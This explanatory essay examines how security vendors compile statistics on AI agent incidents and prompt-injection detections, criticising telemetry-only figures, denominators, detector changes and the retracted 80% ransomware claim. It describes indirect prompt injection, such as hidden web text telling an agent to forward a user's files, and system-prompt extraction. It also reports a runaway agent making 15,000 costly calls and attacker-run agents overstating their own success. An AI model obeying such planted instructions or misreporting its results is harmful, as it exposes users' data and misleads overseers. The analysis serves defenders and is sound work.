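# Security vendors' statistics on AI agent incidents: what telemetry-only figures show and how to weigh them

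## How a security vendor's incident figure is made

Security vendors sell products that defend computer systems, and many also publish statistics on the attacks and failures those products detect. As businesses have taken up AI agents, vendors have started to count incidents involving them. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages, rather than only producing text. An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm, acted outside its authority, or did damage because somebody manipulated it. Publishers define incidents differently, so each figure has to come with its publisher's definition.

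The *AI Security Report 2026*, from the research arm of the security company Check Point, contains a typical statistic. It reports that detections of long prompt-injection payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of everything observed in May. A prompt-injection payload is malicious text placed where an AI system will read it and worded to make the system follow the writer's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is in a web page, file or message that the system opens while working. Check Point's analysts considered the rise consistent with indirect injection becoming an operational threat.

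Check Point's figure comes from telemetry, the records that a vendor's products collect automatically from its customers' systems. To recompute it, an outsider would need the number of prompts those products examined each month, the number they flagged, the length at which a payload counts as long, and some assurance that the customers were much the same in March and May. It would also help to know whether Check Point changed its detector between those months and how many of the flagged payloads a person looked at. Check Point printed a chart of monthly rates beside the claim but gave no totals, length cut-off or customer count, so an outsider cannot recompute the figure.

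A telemetry-only figure is a number that comes solely from the publisher's own telemetry, when the publisher does not release the underlying data. Such a figure may well be right, and often the vendor is the only party that saw the events.

### From event to headline

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains hidden text that tells the agent to forward the employee's files to a stranger. The agent may ignore the text, try to obey and be blocked, or send the files. The vendor learns of this only if the customer has bought a product that is placed where it can detect what happened, and has switched it on.

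The incidents a vendor can count therefore depend on where it puts its sensors and who buys its products. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on sensors in laptops and servers, firewalls, email, cloud services, networks and login systems, across more than 625,000 customers. Sophos' analysts still concede that AI assistance in an attack is often "invisible in telemetry", and that AI-assisted attacks are likely more prevalent than any vendor can directly show. In most of the AI-run intrusions that Check Point Research documented, the attacker's own mistakes or monitoring by the AI provider revealed the AI's role, rather than anything the victim had installed. Both remarks concern attackers who use AI, not attacks on agents, but the sensors have the same sort of gap in both cases.

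Vendors often publish the size of their whole customer base but seldom the number of customers who run the sensor behind a particular figure, which can be far smaller. Check Point protects more than 100,000 organisations, but that total includes customers of its network, email, mobile, cloud and AI products, so it doesn't show how many organisations' AI prompts the company sees.

Some vendors also collect attack data outside their customers' systems. In *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026*, Rojas-Carulla described attacks that his team at Lakera, a Check Point company, analysed in the last quarter of 2025. The data came from systems protected by Lakera's product Guard and from Gandalf: Agent Breaker, an online game in which players try to subvert AI agents. People who attack agents for fun or practice may behave quite differently from people who want to rob a company, so what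 the combined data shows about "attackers" depends on how much of it comes from each group.

After a sensor picks up a piece of text, a rule or a classifier (a program that scores text and flags whatever scores above a threshold) checks it, and each flag counts as one detection. A detection does not confirm an attack, let alone harm. The flagged text could be a real attack that the agent ignored, a security team's test of its own system, or an article about prompt injection that quotes an example. The vendor decides what the rule looks for, where the threshold sits and when to update either, and it normally keeps all of this private. There is a decent reason to keep the threshold private, since an attacker who knew it would write text that scores just below it. That reason is weaker for the share of harmless text that the rule flags by mistake, or for the dates on which the rule changed.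 A better detector rolled out in April can raise May's count even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

How closely a detection resembles an incident also depends on what the rule looks for. Check Point publishes a second series, on "high-risk" prompts, meaning prompts that share sensitive corporate, personal or regulated data with an outside AI service. Most of these involve no attacker, and many may not involve an agent either, as when an employee pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Detectors can also miss real incidents. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from Mandiant, a security firm, in which an accounting agent fell into a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in under an hour and disrupted live business transactions. Nobody had attacked the agent, so a prompt-injection detector would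 have had nothing to flag.

Analysts then group the detections and count them, choosing the unit, the categories (such as "long" and "short" payloads) and the period. If one attacker sends the same text 500 times, analysts can count that as 500 detections or as one campaign. If a thousand agents visit one poisoned page, that produces a thousand detections of a single piece of malicious text. Vendors usually publish the count without the grouping rule.

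A bare count says little, so the vendor turns it into a percentage or a growth rate, and for a percentage it needs a denominator: the total against which it sets the count, such as all prompts scanned or all customers observed. Take an invented vendor that examines 1 million prompts in March and flags 2,000 of them, then examines 5 million in May and flags 10,000. Its detections have risen fivefold. Its detection rate has stayed at 0.2%, and the whole rise comes from new customers or heavier use. Both statements are true, and a reader who sees only the first will probably conclude that attacks are surging. (Check Point's own chart plots a median rate, while the company's sentence speaks of detections.)

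The choice between prompts and organisations as the denominator matters even more. Check Point Research found that about 4% of prompts were high-risk by May 2026, and also that between 87% and 93% of organisations had at least one high-risk interaction each month. The second number sounds far worse, but a little arithmetic takes most of the alarm out of it. The average user sent 70 prompts in May. If each prompt independently had a 4% chance of being high-risk, the chance that one average user sends at least one in a month would be

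1 − 0.96⁷⁰ ≈ 0.94,

or 94%. A firm with a single employee on AI tools would already be at the top of the published range. Risky prompts surely cluster in certain people and certain firms, so the sum is rough. Still, any "at least one" share climbs towards 100% as use grows, even when the rate per prompt stays put.

The wording of a denominator can also change between publications. Check Point's bulletin for May, carried in Express Computer's *Global cyber attacks ease in May 2026, but ransomware surges 48%* (2026), gave the share as 91% "of organisations using GenAI tools regularly". The annual report applies the comparable range simply to "organizations". That total may or may not include firms that hardly use AI, and the percentage means something different in each case.

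A growth rate also depends on which month the vendor starts from. Check Point reported that the share of high-risk prompts in Latin America rose 13%, from 3.68% in January to 4.15% in May. Measured from the lowest month on its chart, 3.47%, the rise would have been 20%. Check Point used the more natural baseline here, which gave the smaller figure.

### What happens to the wording

By this stage the figure has several qualifiers, which people tend to drop when they shorten it. Check Point (2026) kept them in its July press release, which reported a roughly fivefold rise in detections of long payloads. The release ends with questions and answers meant "to support accurate summarization and citation". On the promotional page for the same report, Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), the headline became "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3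 Months". The headline presents rule detections as attacks and omits the restriction to long payloads, although the smaller text underneath mentions both qualifiers. Another headline on that page puts serious data exposure risk at 1 in 17 AI prompts. That is the rate for one industry, business services, at 5.91%, as Check Point Research correctly state on their summary page. The rate across all industries from January to May was 3.45%, or about 1 in 29.

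Journalists working from this material can leave out or change details. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) left out the fivefold figure but repeated the 87% to 93% range, without the number of organisations behind it. In Lakera's data on the end of 2025, Check Point Research had found that the most common goal of the attacks it reviewed was to extract the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* called this the most common attacker objective of the quarter, so a finding about one company's data reads as a finding about attackers in general.

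News coverage sometimes adds a causal claim to a vendor's figure. In January Check Point (2026) announced that organisations had faced an average of 1,968 cyber attacks a week in 2025, up 70% since 2023, "as attackers increasingly leverage automation and AI". Gadget's *AI drives global hack attacks to new record* reprinted much of the release almost word for word, but turned the ambiguous "as" into a claim that the record resulted from attackers using automation and AI. The weekly average covers cyber attacks in general, so it cannot show on its own what drove the increase. The news story adds no evidence to the press release, because every outlet that repeats the number relies on the same set of sensors.

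### Four kinds of figure, side by side

Readers often see telemetry figures in roundups, alongside numbers obtained in other ways. A telemetry count totals what a vendor's detectors flagged on the systems they watch. A scan of public material searches web pages, code packages or servers that anyone can reach, so another team can in principle repeat it. A survey asks people what happened at their organisations. In the survey for Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report*, 78% of organisations reported "confirmed or suspected" AI-related incidents, according to Rallies' *Check Point Finds 78% AI Incidents and 51-Point Security Enforcement Gap*. A case report describes one event in detail. Sophos, for example, found an attacker running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network to write and test malware.

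Check Point Research put three of the four into one paragraph. It cited a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found roughly 15,300 indirect-injection payloads, then ten verified cases aimed at fraud, data destruction or the theft of access keys, and then the fivefold rise in its own telemetry, which it said "tells the same story." All three show someone planting instructions for AI systems, but they measure different things. The scan found about one payload for every 78,000 addresses, while the telemetry approached one detection in every hundred items observed. These rates don't conflict, because the scan covered the public web and the telemetry covered only what passed through Check Point's products. Some of the web payloads also came from marketers who wanted an AI tool to describe their product favorably, which is much less serious than the theft and destruction attempted in the ten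 verified cases.

### Who relies on the figures

Check Point names its intended readers as security chiefs, attack-monitoring teams, AI system architects, and risk and compliance officers. Many of these people buy security products or advise those who do, and vendors write with that in mind. On its blog, Check Point (2026) followed the fivefold figure and the report's other findings with descriptions of the products it sells to address them. A buyer who mistakes a count of detections for a count of losses will overestimate both the danger and the value of the product that produced the count. A buyer can also underestimate the danger, since a low count may only mean that the sensors are in the wrong place.

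An insurer needs both the frequency and the size of losses to price a policy, and detections don't come with a loss amount. The runaway accounting agent caused a loss of about $50,000, but an insurer can't estimate frequency from one case. Journalists have less time and mostly need to know whether a number describes the world or only one company's customers.

In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut the deadline for federal agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws to three days. According to Sophos, CISA cited AI as a factor in the shrinking time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. Officials considering such a rule need to know whether a rise in recorded incidents reflects more attacks or more sensors.

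Incident registers are public lists with one record per event, so their editors cannot enter a fivefold rise in detections, which identifies no particular event. They can enter a single case, but the record may later need correcting. In August 2025 the security firm ESET reported PromptLock as AI-powered ransomware. According to Sophos, it later turned out to be most likely an academic proof of concept that no criminal had ever used.

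## Which incident claims can be shown false

Whether an outsider can show an incident claim false depends on the kind of claim and on who holds the evidence. ESET revised its account of PromptLock after the program's makers recognised it and contacted the company. Nobody outside Check Point could show that the fivefold rise in that company's detections was false.

### Popper's asymmetry

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper called a statement falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The universal statement "no AI agent has ever leaked a customer's files" is falsifiable because a single leak would refute it, though no number of agents that haven't leaked files can prove it. One leak would prove the existence claim "an AI agent has leaked a customer's files", but no failed search can refute it, because the leak may have happened somewhere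 nobody looked. An existence claim with no limits of place or time therefore isn't falsifiable.

One solid case is enough to prove an existence claim, such as "an AI agent has leaked files". If nobody has produced a solid case, a sceptic has nothing to test unless the claim specifies a place and time. For example, "An agent at this company leaked files on 3 May" would be false if complete logs for that day showed no leak.

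Popper was writing about scientific laws, and he wanted refutations that other people could reproduce. Nobody can rerun an incident, so any later check depends on the files, logs and witnesses that remain.

### Six forms of incident claim

A **dated event** has a place and a time. For example, Sophos reported that an attacker ran about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network in May 2026. Sophos' analysts could examine the attacker's device, which also let them question some of what they found on it. In their documentation, the agents reported near-universal success against the security products they were testing, but the analysts judged that the evidence didn't fully support this.

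Without the place and time, the claim is only that something has happened, for example that malware has queried a language model while running. LameHug, a program that Sophos describes, proves this because it queried a hosted model for Windows commands suited to each machine it infected. If LameHug turned out to be a hoax, the claim could still be true, since some other program might have done the same.

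A **count** combines two statements, "at least this many" and "no more than this many". If a vendor says it recorded 10,000 detections, its log can show that the number is too high or too low. A count of events in the world usually means only "at least this many". Check Point Research verified ten cases of indirect injection, and an eleventh would not contradict that count, because the company never said there were only ten.

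A **rate** can survive any single counterexample. If somebody says that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI (ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files for payment), one attack without AI fits comfortably. For a closed set of records, a recount settles the matter. For attacks in general, a sample can only make the rate very unlikely. Suppose investigators pick ten attacks at random and find that none used AI. If the true rate were 80%, the chance of that would be

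0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. Ten cases would be enough to sink the claim, provided that the investigators really did pick at random and could tell whether an attack used AI.

A **trend** claim compares two counts or rates on the assumption that both were measured the same way. A critic could use a vendor's logs to refute "our detections rose fivefold", but to refute "attacks rose fivefold" they would also need to know what had changed in the detector and the customer base.

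**"The first ever"** combines an existence claim (this is a case) with a universal one (there was no earlier case). Someone can disprove it by showing that the finder misread the case or by finding an older one. Since nobody can search everywhere, careful writers say "first known", as ESET (2025) did in its research post on PromptLock. The headline of the company's press release left out "known".

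### Falsifiable in principle, checkable in practice

People often confuse the question of whether any observation could contradict a claim with the question of whether an outsider can obtain that observation. A claim is checkable only if someone other than the claimant can obtain the evidence that would settle it. The table applies both questions to one claim of each form.

| Claim | What would refute it | Who could look |
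|---|---|---|
| Dated event: an attacker ran AI agents in a Sophos customer's network in May 2026 | Files on the device that show no agents at work | Sophos and perhaps the customer |
| "This has happened": malware has queried a language model while running | Nothing, though one sample proves it | Anyone with a sample can confirm it |
| Count: a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses found roughly 15,300 payloads | Saved scan results with a different total | Whoever ran the scan; others can only rescan a web that has since changed |
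| Rate: about 4% of prompts were high-risk in May 2026 | Logs that give another share | Check Point |
| Trend: detections of long payloads rose about fivefold from March to May 2026 | Logs for both months | Check Point |
| First: PromptLock was the first known AI-powered ransomware | An older case that somebody had already reported | Anyone with access to old malware reports |

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) considered the closely related problem of how outsiders can tell whether to believe AI developers who promise that their systems are safe, secure, fair or private. They defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge by evidence and arguments. They wrote that developers' claims are often too vague for outsiders to judge, given how little information is public.

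That complaint covers two faults, vagueness and a lack of information. A claimant can fix vagueness by rewriting a sentence, but supplying the missing information means releasing data or letting someone else inspect it. This is why Brundage and colleagues recommend work on third-party auditing as an alternative to companies' self-assessments.

The main fault of most telemetry-only figures is that outsiders can't test them. Check Point's claim that detections rose fivefold from March to May is falsifiable, because an auditor with the company's logs could take the prompts from both months, apply the company's own length cut-off, and run a single version of the detector over them. The auditor might find that detections had doubled, or risen ninefold. A customer can check only its own logs, and a flat count at one firm is compatible with a steep rise across thousands. A lower count at a rival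 vendor over the same months wouldn't refute the claim either, because the rival has different customers.

Even the auditor could not recount logs that the vendor has deleted. To tell which detections were real attacks, the auditor would have to read the flagged text, some of which will contain customers' confidential material.

Brundage and colleagues also borrow a way of laying out a case from the aviation, nuclear and defence industries. Engineers there separate the claim, the evidence and the argument that links them, and they treat anything asserted without justification as an assumption. Check Point published a claim (the fivefold rise) and some evidence (its chart of monthly rates). It gave no argument that the detector and the mix of customers stayed comparable between March and May, so their comparability is an assumption. Check Point could have supplied much of that argument in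 two sentences without exposing any customer.

None of this shows the figure is wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn that people who can't verify most of the claims they encounter may come to trust or reject claims blindly.

### Wording that nothing could contradict

Even an auditor with every log could not show some claims to be false, usually because a key word is undefined. Suppose a vendor announces that 60% of firms had an "AI agent incident" but doesn't define the term. If the auditor finds that most of the incidents were agents giving wrong answers, the vendor can reply that it meant to include those. Whatever the auditor finds, the vendor can choose a definition afterwards that fits.

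Counting suspected incidents along with confirmed ones causes a similar problem. In the survey for Check Point's cloud report, 78% of organisations reported confirmed or suspected AI-related incidents. A firm that suspected its agent of leaking data stays in the 78% even if an investigation clears the agent, because the firm did suspect it. A recount of the questionnaires could show that the true share was, say, 70%, but investigating the events could not change the figure.

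A claim that uses "up to" can be shown false only by a higher value. If a vendor says that agents expose "up to 40%" of the files they open, a reader who suspects exaggeration could not disprove it with a thousand cases at 2%. A claim that uses "could" is even weaker. ESET wrote in its PromptLock post that malicious use of public AI tools "could supercharge ransomware", and nothing would contradict that claim even if ransomware never changed again.

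The hardest claims to test are about things nobody can observe, such as Sophos' remark that AI-assisted attacks are likely more common than any vendor can show. To refute it, someone would have to know how many attacks used AI without leaving evidence of it, which by definition nobody does.

The remark may still be reasonable. Suppose investigators can prove AI use in a share *v* of attacks, and a fraction *d* of AI-assisted attacks leave such proof. The true share of AI-assisted attacks is then *v*/*d*. With invented numbers, if *v* is 2% and *d* is one half, the true share is 4%. If *d* is only one tenth, it is 20%. Because *d* can't be more than 1, the true share is at least the proven share, as long as the proven cases are genuine.

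There is also good reason to think that *d* is well below 1. Sophos could prove AI use in its May case only because the attacker had left his development tools on a device that its analysts could examine. They found no evidence of AI inside the malware he deployed. He went on to use the agents' output in ransomware attacks, and a victim with only the finished program to study might well have taken it for ordinary malware. Other evidence of AI use comes from outside telemetry. According to Sophos, leaked chats from a ransomware gang called The Gentlemen confirmed that its members used AI.

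So the remark is roughly right about the direction but doesn't give a size. Nobody knows *d*, and a true share of 3% would be as consistent with the remark as one of 60%. Brundage and colleagues concede that some important claims can't be verified, and this is probably one of them. Using the unseen attacks to defend a particular number would be a mistake.

### PromptLock

Outsiders have forced corrections to two well-known claims about AI in ransomware. Both cases show what a critic needs to get a claim corrected, though neither is about an attack on an agent.

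In late August 2025, ESET announced PromptLock, a program its researchers had found on VirusTotal, a public website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. PromptLock contained fixed prompts that it sent to gpt-oss-20b, a freely available OpenAI model running locally. The model replied with small scripts, which PromptLock ran to list the victim's files, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them. ESET published the digital fingerprints of seven samples so other researchers could identify the same files.

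Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, built the program with his colleagues as a research prototype called Ransomware 3.0, to show that a language model could carry out a whole attack. They told iTnews (*Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*) that the confusion arose when they uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET discovered the program's origin two days after the announcement. The update on ESET's own post is dated 3 September.

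ESET described PromptLock more carefully than the later headlines suggest. Its research post states that the malware "was not spotted in actual attacks" and was probably a proof of concept or a work in progress. Its press release (ESET, 2025) has "the first AI-powered ransomware" in the title and "proof of concept" in the summary below. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* then reported that ESET had claimed to find it "in the wild", meaning in use by criminals. This is nearly the opposite of what ESET wrote in its research post.

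In the 3 September update, ESET conceded only that the university's prototype "closely resembles" the samples, and maintained that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is right if ransomware means any program that can lock up files for extortion, which includes a laboratory prototype, but wrong if the word requires a criminal who means to use it. PromptLock had no victim under either definition, so it doesn't belong in a count of incidents.

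Other analysts could examine what the code did from the public samples, but only its makers could establish where it came from. In this case the makers were academics with every reason to come forward, but criminals would have kept quiet.

### The 80% paper

In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that "80.83% of recorded ransomware events were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". Two of its four authors worked at MIT's Sloan business school and two at Safe Security, a company that sells tools for managing cyber risk. The figure covers attacks by gangs that use AI somewhere in their work, but the executive summary said that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks." By September, Sivesind (2025) had written in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

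The authors published their numbers, so anyone could add them up. They listed eight "AI-enabled" gangs, from LockBit with 815 attacks down to FunkSec with 74. The eight totals sum to exactly 2,272, the number of attacks they linked to AI. They had therefore counted every attack by a listed gang, whether or not anything connected it with AI.

The denominator, 2,811, is even odder. The authors gave it as the total number of ransomware events recorded in 2023 and 2024, but a later table breaks down ten gangs' attacks by year, and its 2024 column alone also sums to exactly 2,811. The total therefore seems to leave out every other ransomware gang and all of 2023. That table's heading describes all ten gangs as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%. The authors got 80.83% because two of the ten, Play and Medusa, are missing from the list of eight.

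The evidence that the gangs used AI was thin. Only two of the sources cited beside the eight names mention AI in their titles. One is a Check Point Research article on FunkSec, which accounted for 2.6% of the attacks. The other is about Akira, and its title includes the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the 314 Akira attacks the authors counted were from 2024.

Security researchers criticised the paper in the autumn. Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of the gangs, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that it described almost every major group as using AI without any evidence, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He also said it treated Emotet, malware that by his account hadn't existed for years, as AI-driven. Socket's *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware* pointed to the financial interests involved.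 Safe Security markets an AI-driven product, the paper urged organisations to embrace AI in managing cyber risk, and the MIT programme that published it takes payment from member companies. Socket is also a security vendor. These commercial interests are a reason to check the paper's figure, but the arithmetic is a much stronger reason to doubt it.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also removed references to the paper from an article by Church, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, where an editor's note acknowledges the change. Neither note says the 80% figure was wrong. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was growing, that companies could prepare, and that "we should find a way to measure it". The last point is hard to reconcile with a percentage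 given to two decimal places.

The critics could refute the total, but not the claim that a particular gang uses AI, because a single instance makes that claim true and the paper's tables set no minimum level of use. If one LockBit member once asked a chatbot to tidy up a ransom note, LockBit is arguably AI-enabled and all 815 attacks go into the total. Beaumont could report that he had seen no such use, but the authors could always reply that he hadn't seen everything.

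The critics had a list of gangs, a table of totals and a set of footnotes to work from. If Safe Security had published the same 80% figure without these, as a finding from its own sensors, Beaumont could have objected that it didn't match the attacks he saw. The company could have answered that its customers saw different ones, and people might still be citing the figure.

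## Counts from a vendor's own telemetry

Check Point's AI figures come from private sensors of that kind, but an outsider can use its report, product pages and release logs to work out roughly what each figure measures and what else could have affected it.

### The Check Point figures

The table lists the main telemetry rates from Check Point Research's 2026 report and what a reader would still need to interpret them. The report has no chapter on method.

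| Figure | Period | What Check Point counted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long payloads: up about fivefold, to nearly 1% | March to May 2026 | Items that a detector flagged as malicious and long | Length cut-off, number of items and customers, error rates |
| High-risk prompts: up from 2% to 4% | October 2025 to May 2026 | Prompts flagged as sharing sensitive data with an outside AI service | Test for "sensitive", number of prompts, users and customers |
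| High-risk prompts by region: 2.88% (Asia-Pacific) to 3.95% (Europe) | January to May 2026 | The same | Customers and prompts per region, mix of industries |
| High-risk prompts by industry: 0.65% (information technology) to 5.91% (business services) | January to May 2026 | The same | Customers and prompts per industry, share from the largest customer |

The fivefold rise is in the share of traffic flagged as long payloads, from a little under 0.2% in March to a little under 1% in May. The chart beside the claim plots a median detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1.0%, and the text describes long payloads as "approaching 1% of everything observed" in May. However, the report's pull quote and the press release use the word "detections", which suggests a count. The count probably rose by more than fivefold. For example, if Check Point's products scanned twice as many items in May as in March,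 the number of detections rose about tenfold.

The rate's denominator is less clear. "Everything observed" suggests that Check Point divided the flagged long payloads by all the items it scanned, long and short. If so, the rate can rise just because long items become more common. With invented numbers, suppose the detector flags 4% of long items in both months, and long items grow from 5% of traffic to 25%. The flagged share of all traffic then rises from 0.2% to 1%, though a long item is no more likely to be malicious than before. This is plausible because Check Point Research reports that prompts came to include large blocks of web pages and documents as agents spread. If Check Point divided by long items only, a growing share of long items would not explain the rise.

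Check Point also did not say what it took the median of, which could be customers, applications or days. A median over customers has the advantage that one customer under heavy attack can hardly move it, but it is sensitive to which customers join. Suppose five customers have detection rates of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1.0% and 1.2%, so the median is 0.2%. If two more join, each with a rate of 1.1%, the median rises fivefold to 1.0%, even though none of the original five customers' rates changed.

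Check Point also used length as a proxy for indirect injection, which it didn't measure directly. Its analysts linked the rise to indirect injection because large payloads are more typical of attacks on agents and of attacks hidden in content. That is plausible, but a person who pastes a forty-page document into a chatbot also produces a long item. Lakera's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026), dated 1 June, just after the last month on the chart, announced a product that inventories a customer's agents and the tools they use. Before then, Check Point may have had no dependable way to tell which traffic came from agents.

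The doubling of high-risk prompts is also a change in a rate, from 2% to 4%. The main text clearly dates it from October to May, which is seven months, but the report's introduction and pull quote describe it as a year. Both percentages are rounded, so the first could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5% and the second anything from 3.5% to 4.5%, which means the rate grew by a factor of between 1.4 and 3. Most of the growth seems to have come early, because the average for January to May was already 3.45%, and Check Point Research notes that the rate stabilised in the later months. The first place to look for an explanation is therefore the turn of the year, including any change in the rules or the customers around that time.

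Check Point draws a policy lesson from the regional rates. Europe has strict data-protection law and the highest share of high-risk prompts, which its analysts take as a sign that regulation alone doesn't prevent risky use. The gap between Europe and North America is 0.62 percentage points, while the gap between business services and information technology is 5.26. If business services sent 12% more of Europe's prompts than of North America's, and information technology 12% less, that alone would produce a gap of

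0.12 × 5.26 ≈ 0.63

percentage points. European employees needn't behave any differently. The industry rates have an oddity of their own, in that software firms come out at 3.52% and information technology firms at 0.65%. The two do rather similar work, so a few large customers may dominate one of the groups.

### Agent figures from other vendors

Several other vendors published figures in 2026 that people might cite as evidence about agents. Sophos relays one from BeyondTrust, a company that manages access rights, which reported a 466.7% increase in active AI agents inside businesses over the past year. This figure measures growth in the number of agents, not incidents. Sophos doesn't give the number of agents or businesses behind the percentage, so it could describe a rise from 3 agents to 17 or from 3,000 to 17,000.

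Sophos also cites a count from Zscaler, a cloud security company, of 410 million data-loss policy violations involving ChatGPT alone. A violation is a prompt or upload that breaks a rule about sensitive data. The count depends on how many rules are switched on, so a firm that tightens its policy will record more violations even if its staff do nothing differently.

The security company Straiker is more open about its method. According to its *Methodology, Glossary & Sources*, Straiker's researchers documented more than 1,700 successful exploits against AI agents in commercial use, including coding assistants and agents that control a browser. They built the malicious websites, documents and tools themselves, and graded each exploit by impact, ease and reproducibility. The 1,700 are therefore successes in the company's own tests and may not have affected any customer. Straiker also says its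 team prefers finding new patterns across many agents to examining one agent in depth. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the resulting collection is a poor guide to how often each weakness occurs. The methodology page also doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

### A formula for detections

A detection count depends on several things besides how common attacks are. A short formula keeps them apart:

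D = C × V × [p·s + (1 − p)·f]

Here D is the number of detections, C the number of customers and V the number of items the product scans per customer. The prevalence, p, is the share of scanned items that are real attacks. The detector catches a share s of the attacks and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless items, which is its false-positive rate. In the brackets, p·s is the share of all scanned items that are caught attacks, and (1 − p)·f is the share that are false alarms.

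Suppose an invented vendor has 100 customers in March and scans 10,000 items for each. One item in a thousand is an attack, the detector catches 40% of attacks, and false positives are negligible. The vendor records

100 × 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 400

detections. By May it has 125 customers, each sends twice as much traffic, and an update has raised the share of attacks caught to 80%. The count is now

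125 × 20,000 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 2,000.

Detections rose fivefold (1.25 × 2 × 2) from March to May, while the prevalence of attacks stayed at one in a thousand items. The vendor's customers faced more attacks in total, 2,500 instead of 1,000, because they sent more traffic.

Dividing the count by C × V gives the detection rate, p·s + (1 − p)·f, which is closer to what Check Point charted. New customers and heavier use don't affect this rate, provided that the new traffic resembles the old, but changes in the detector still do. In the example above, the rate still doubles, from 0.04% to 0.08%.

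False positives can distort a rate much more than that. In another invented example, with rates similar to those Check Point reported, 500 of a million scanned items are attacks (p = 0.05%), and the detector catches 90% of them. Only the false-positive rate changes, from about 0.055% to about 0.455%.

| Per million items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 450 | 450 |
| False alarms | about 550 | about 4,550 |
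| All detections | about 1,000 | about 5,000 |
| Detection rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Share of detections that are real | 45% | 9% |

The detection rate has risen fivefold with the same attacks, and the alarms have become much less reliable. The false-positive rate looks tiny throughout, but it applies to nearly a million harmless items, while the catch rate applies to only 500 attacks. Stefan Axelsson, whom Sophos cites, described this as the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection. The problem becomes extreme at the scale of a large monitoring service. If one event in ten billion is a real threat, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events will raise about ten million false alarms for each real threat.

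An eightfold rise in false positives may sound contrived, but longer items could produce one without any change to the detector. If the detector checks a document passage by passage, and each harmless passage has a 0.055% chance of setting it off, then a harmless document of eight passages has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.00055)⁸ ≈ 0.0044,

or 0.44%. What the documents are about matters as well. Sophos, which is developing a scanner for instructions hidden in outside content, warns that security data is full of security language, such as incident reports and descriptions of malware. An agent that starts reading such material for a security team may set off a detector many times a day with nobody attacking it.

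Lakera has published one relevant number. In a product announcement, Lakera (2025) claimed false-positive rates "as low as 0.1-0.2%" for its detector Guard after tuning to a customer's data. Check Point also sells Guard as AI Guardrails, and it is probably a main source of the company's telemetry on prompt injection. If the claim means that Guard flags 0.1% to 0.2% of harmless items, then false alarms alone could account for the whole March level of just under 0.2%, even for customers with a well-tuned detector. But Lakera may have meant the share of alerts that are wrong, in which case at least 998 of every 1,000 detections would be real. It compared its number with a rate of around 20% for tools that look for flaws in source code, and for those tools the term usually means the share of wrong alerts. Lakera didn't define the term, so the claim doesn't show whether the March detections were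 mostly false alarms or nearly all real.

### Detectors change from month to month

Detectors often change within two months, which makes a fivefold rise over that period harder to interpret. CrowdStrike changed the malicious-prompt detector in its product AIDR twice in March 2026. On 6 March, Lapine (2026) announced fewer false positives on harmless prompts that contain words such as "ignore", along with better detection of attacks disguised with emojis, slashes or invisible characters. Fewer false positives lower the count, while better detection raises it. On 30 March, Lapine (2026) announced that the detector now combined several models. Customers got both updates automatically, so a CrowdStrike total for March would mix the output of three versions of the detector.

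Google sells a similar filter called Model Armor. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* records a new model for prompt injection on 25 May 2026, with "significantly reduced false positives" and better detection. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, the filter had been skipping requests whose stated language differed from the one it detected, and began evaluating them on 27 February. This changes V, the number of items scanned, even if nobody sends more prompts.

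Lakera's release log is the most relevant to Check Point's figures. It lists eight numbered versions between 7 November 2025 and 1 June 2026. At least two updated the prompt-injection models, and one of those added coverage of new attack variants. Another removed common phrases from a list of text the detector lets through, which would tend to produce more flags. Check Point's report doesn't mention any of these releases or identify the version that scored each month's traffic.

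An earlier entry in Lakera's *Changelog* (2025) shows that on 7 November the company improved its detector's recall (the share of attacks it catches) on system prompt extraction. This may affect Rojas-Carulla's finding that attackers in the last quarter of 2025 most often tried to extract the system prompt. eSecurity Planet reported that Lakera's study covered a 30-day period in that quarter, so its ranking of attackers' goals could depend on whether those days came before or after the update. In the same release, Lakera also began counting entries from a customer's "deny list" as threats on the analytics pages, which can raise the number of threats a customer sees without any new detection.

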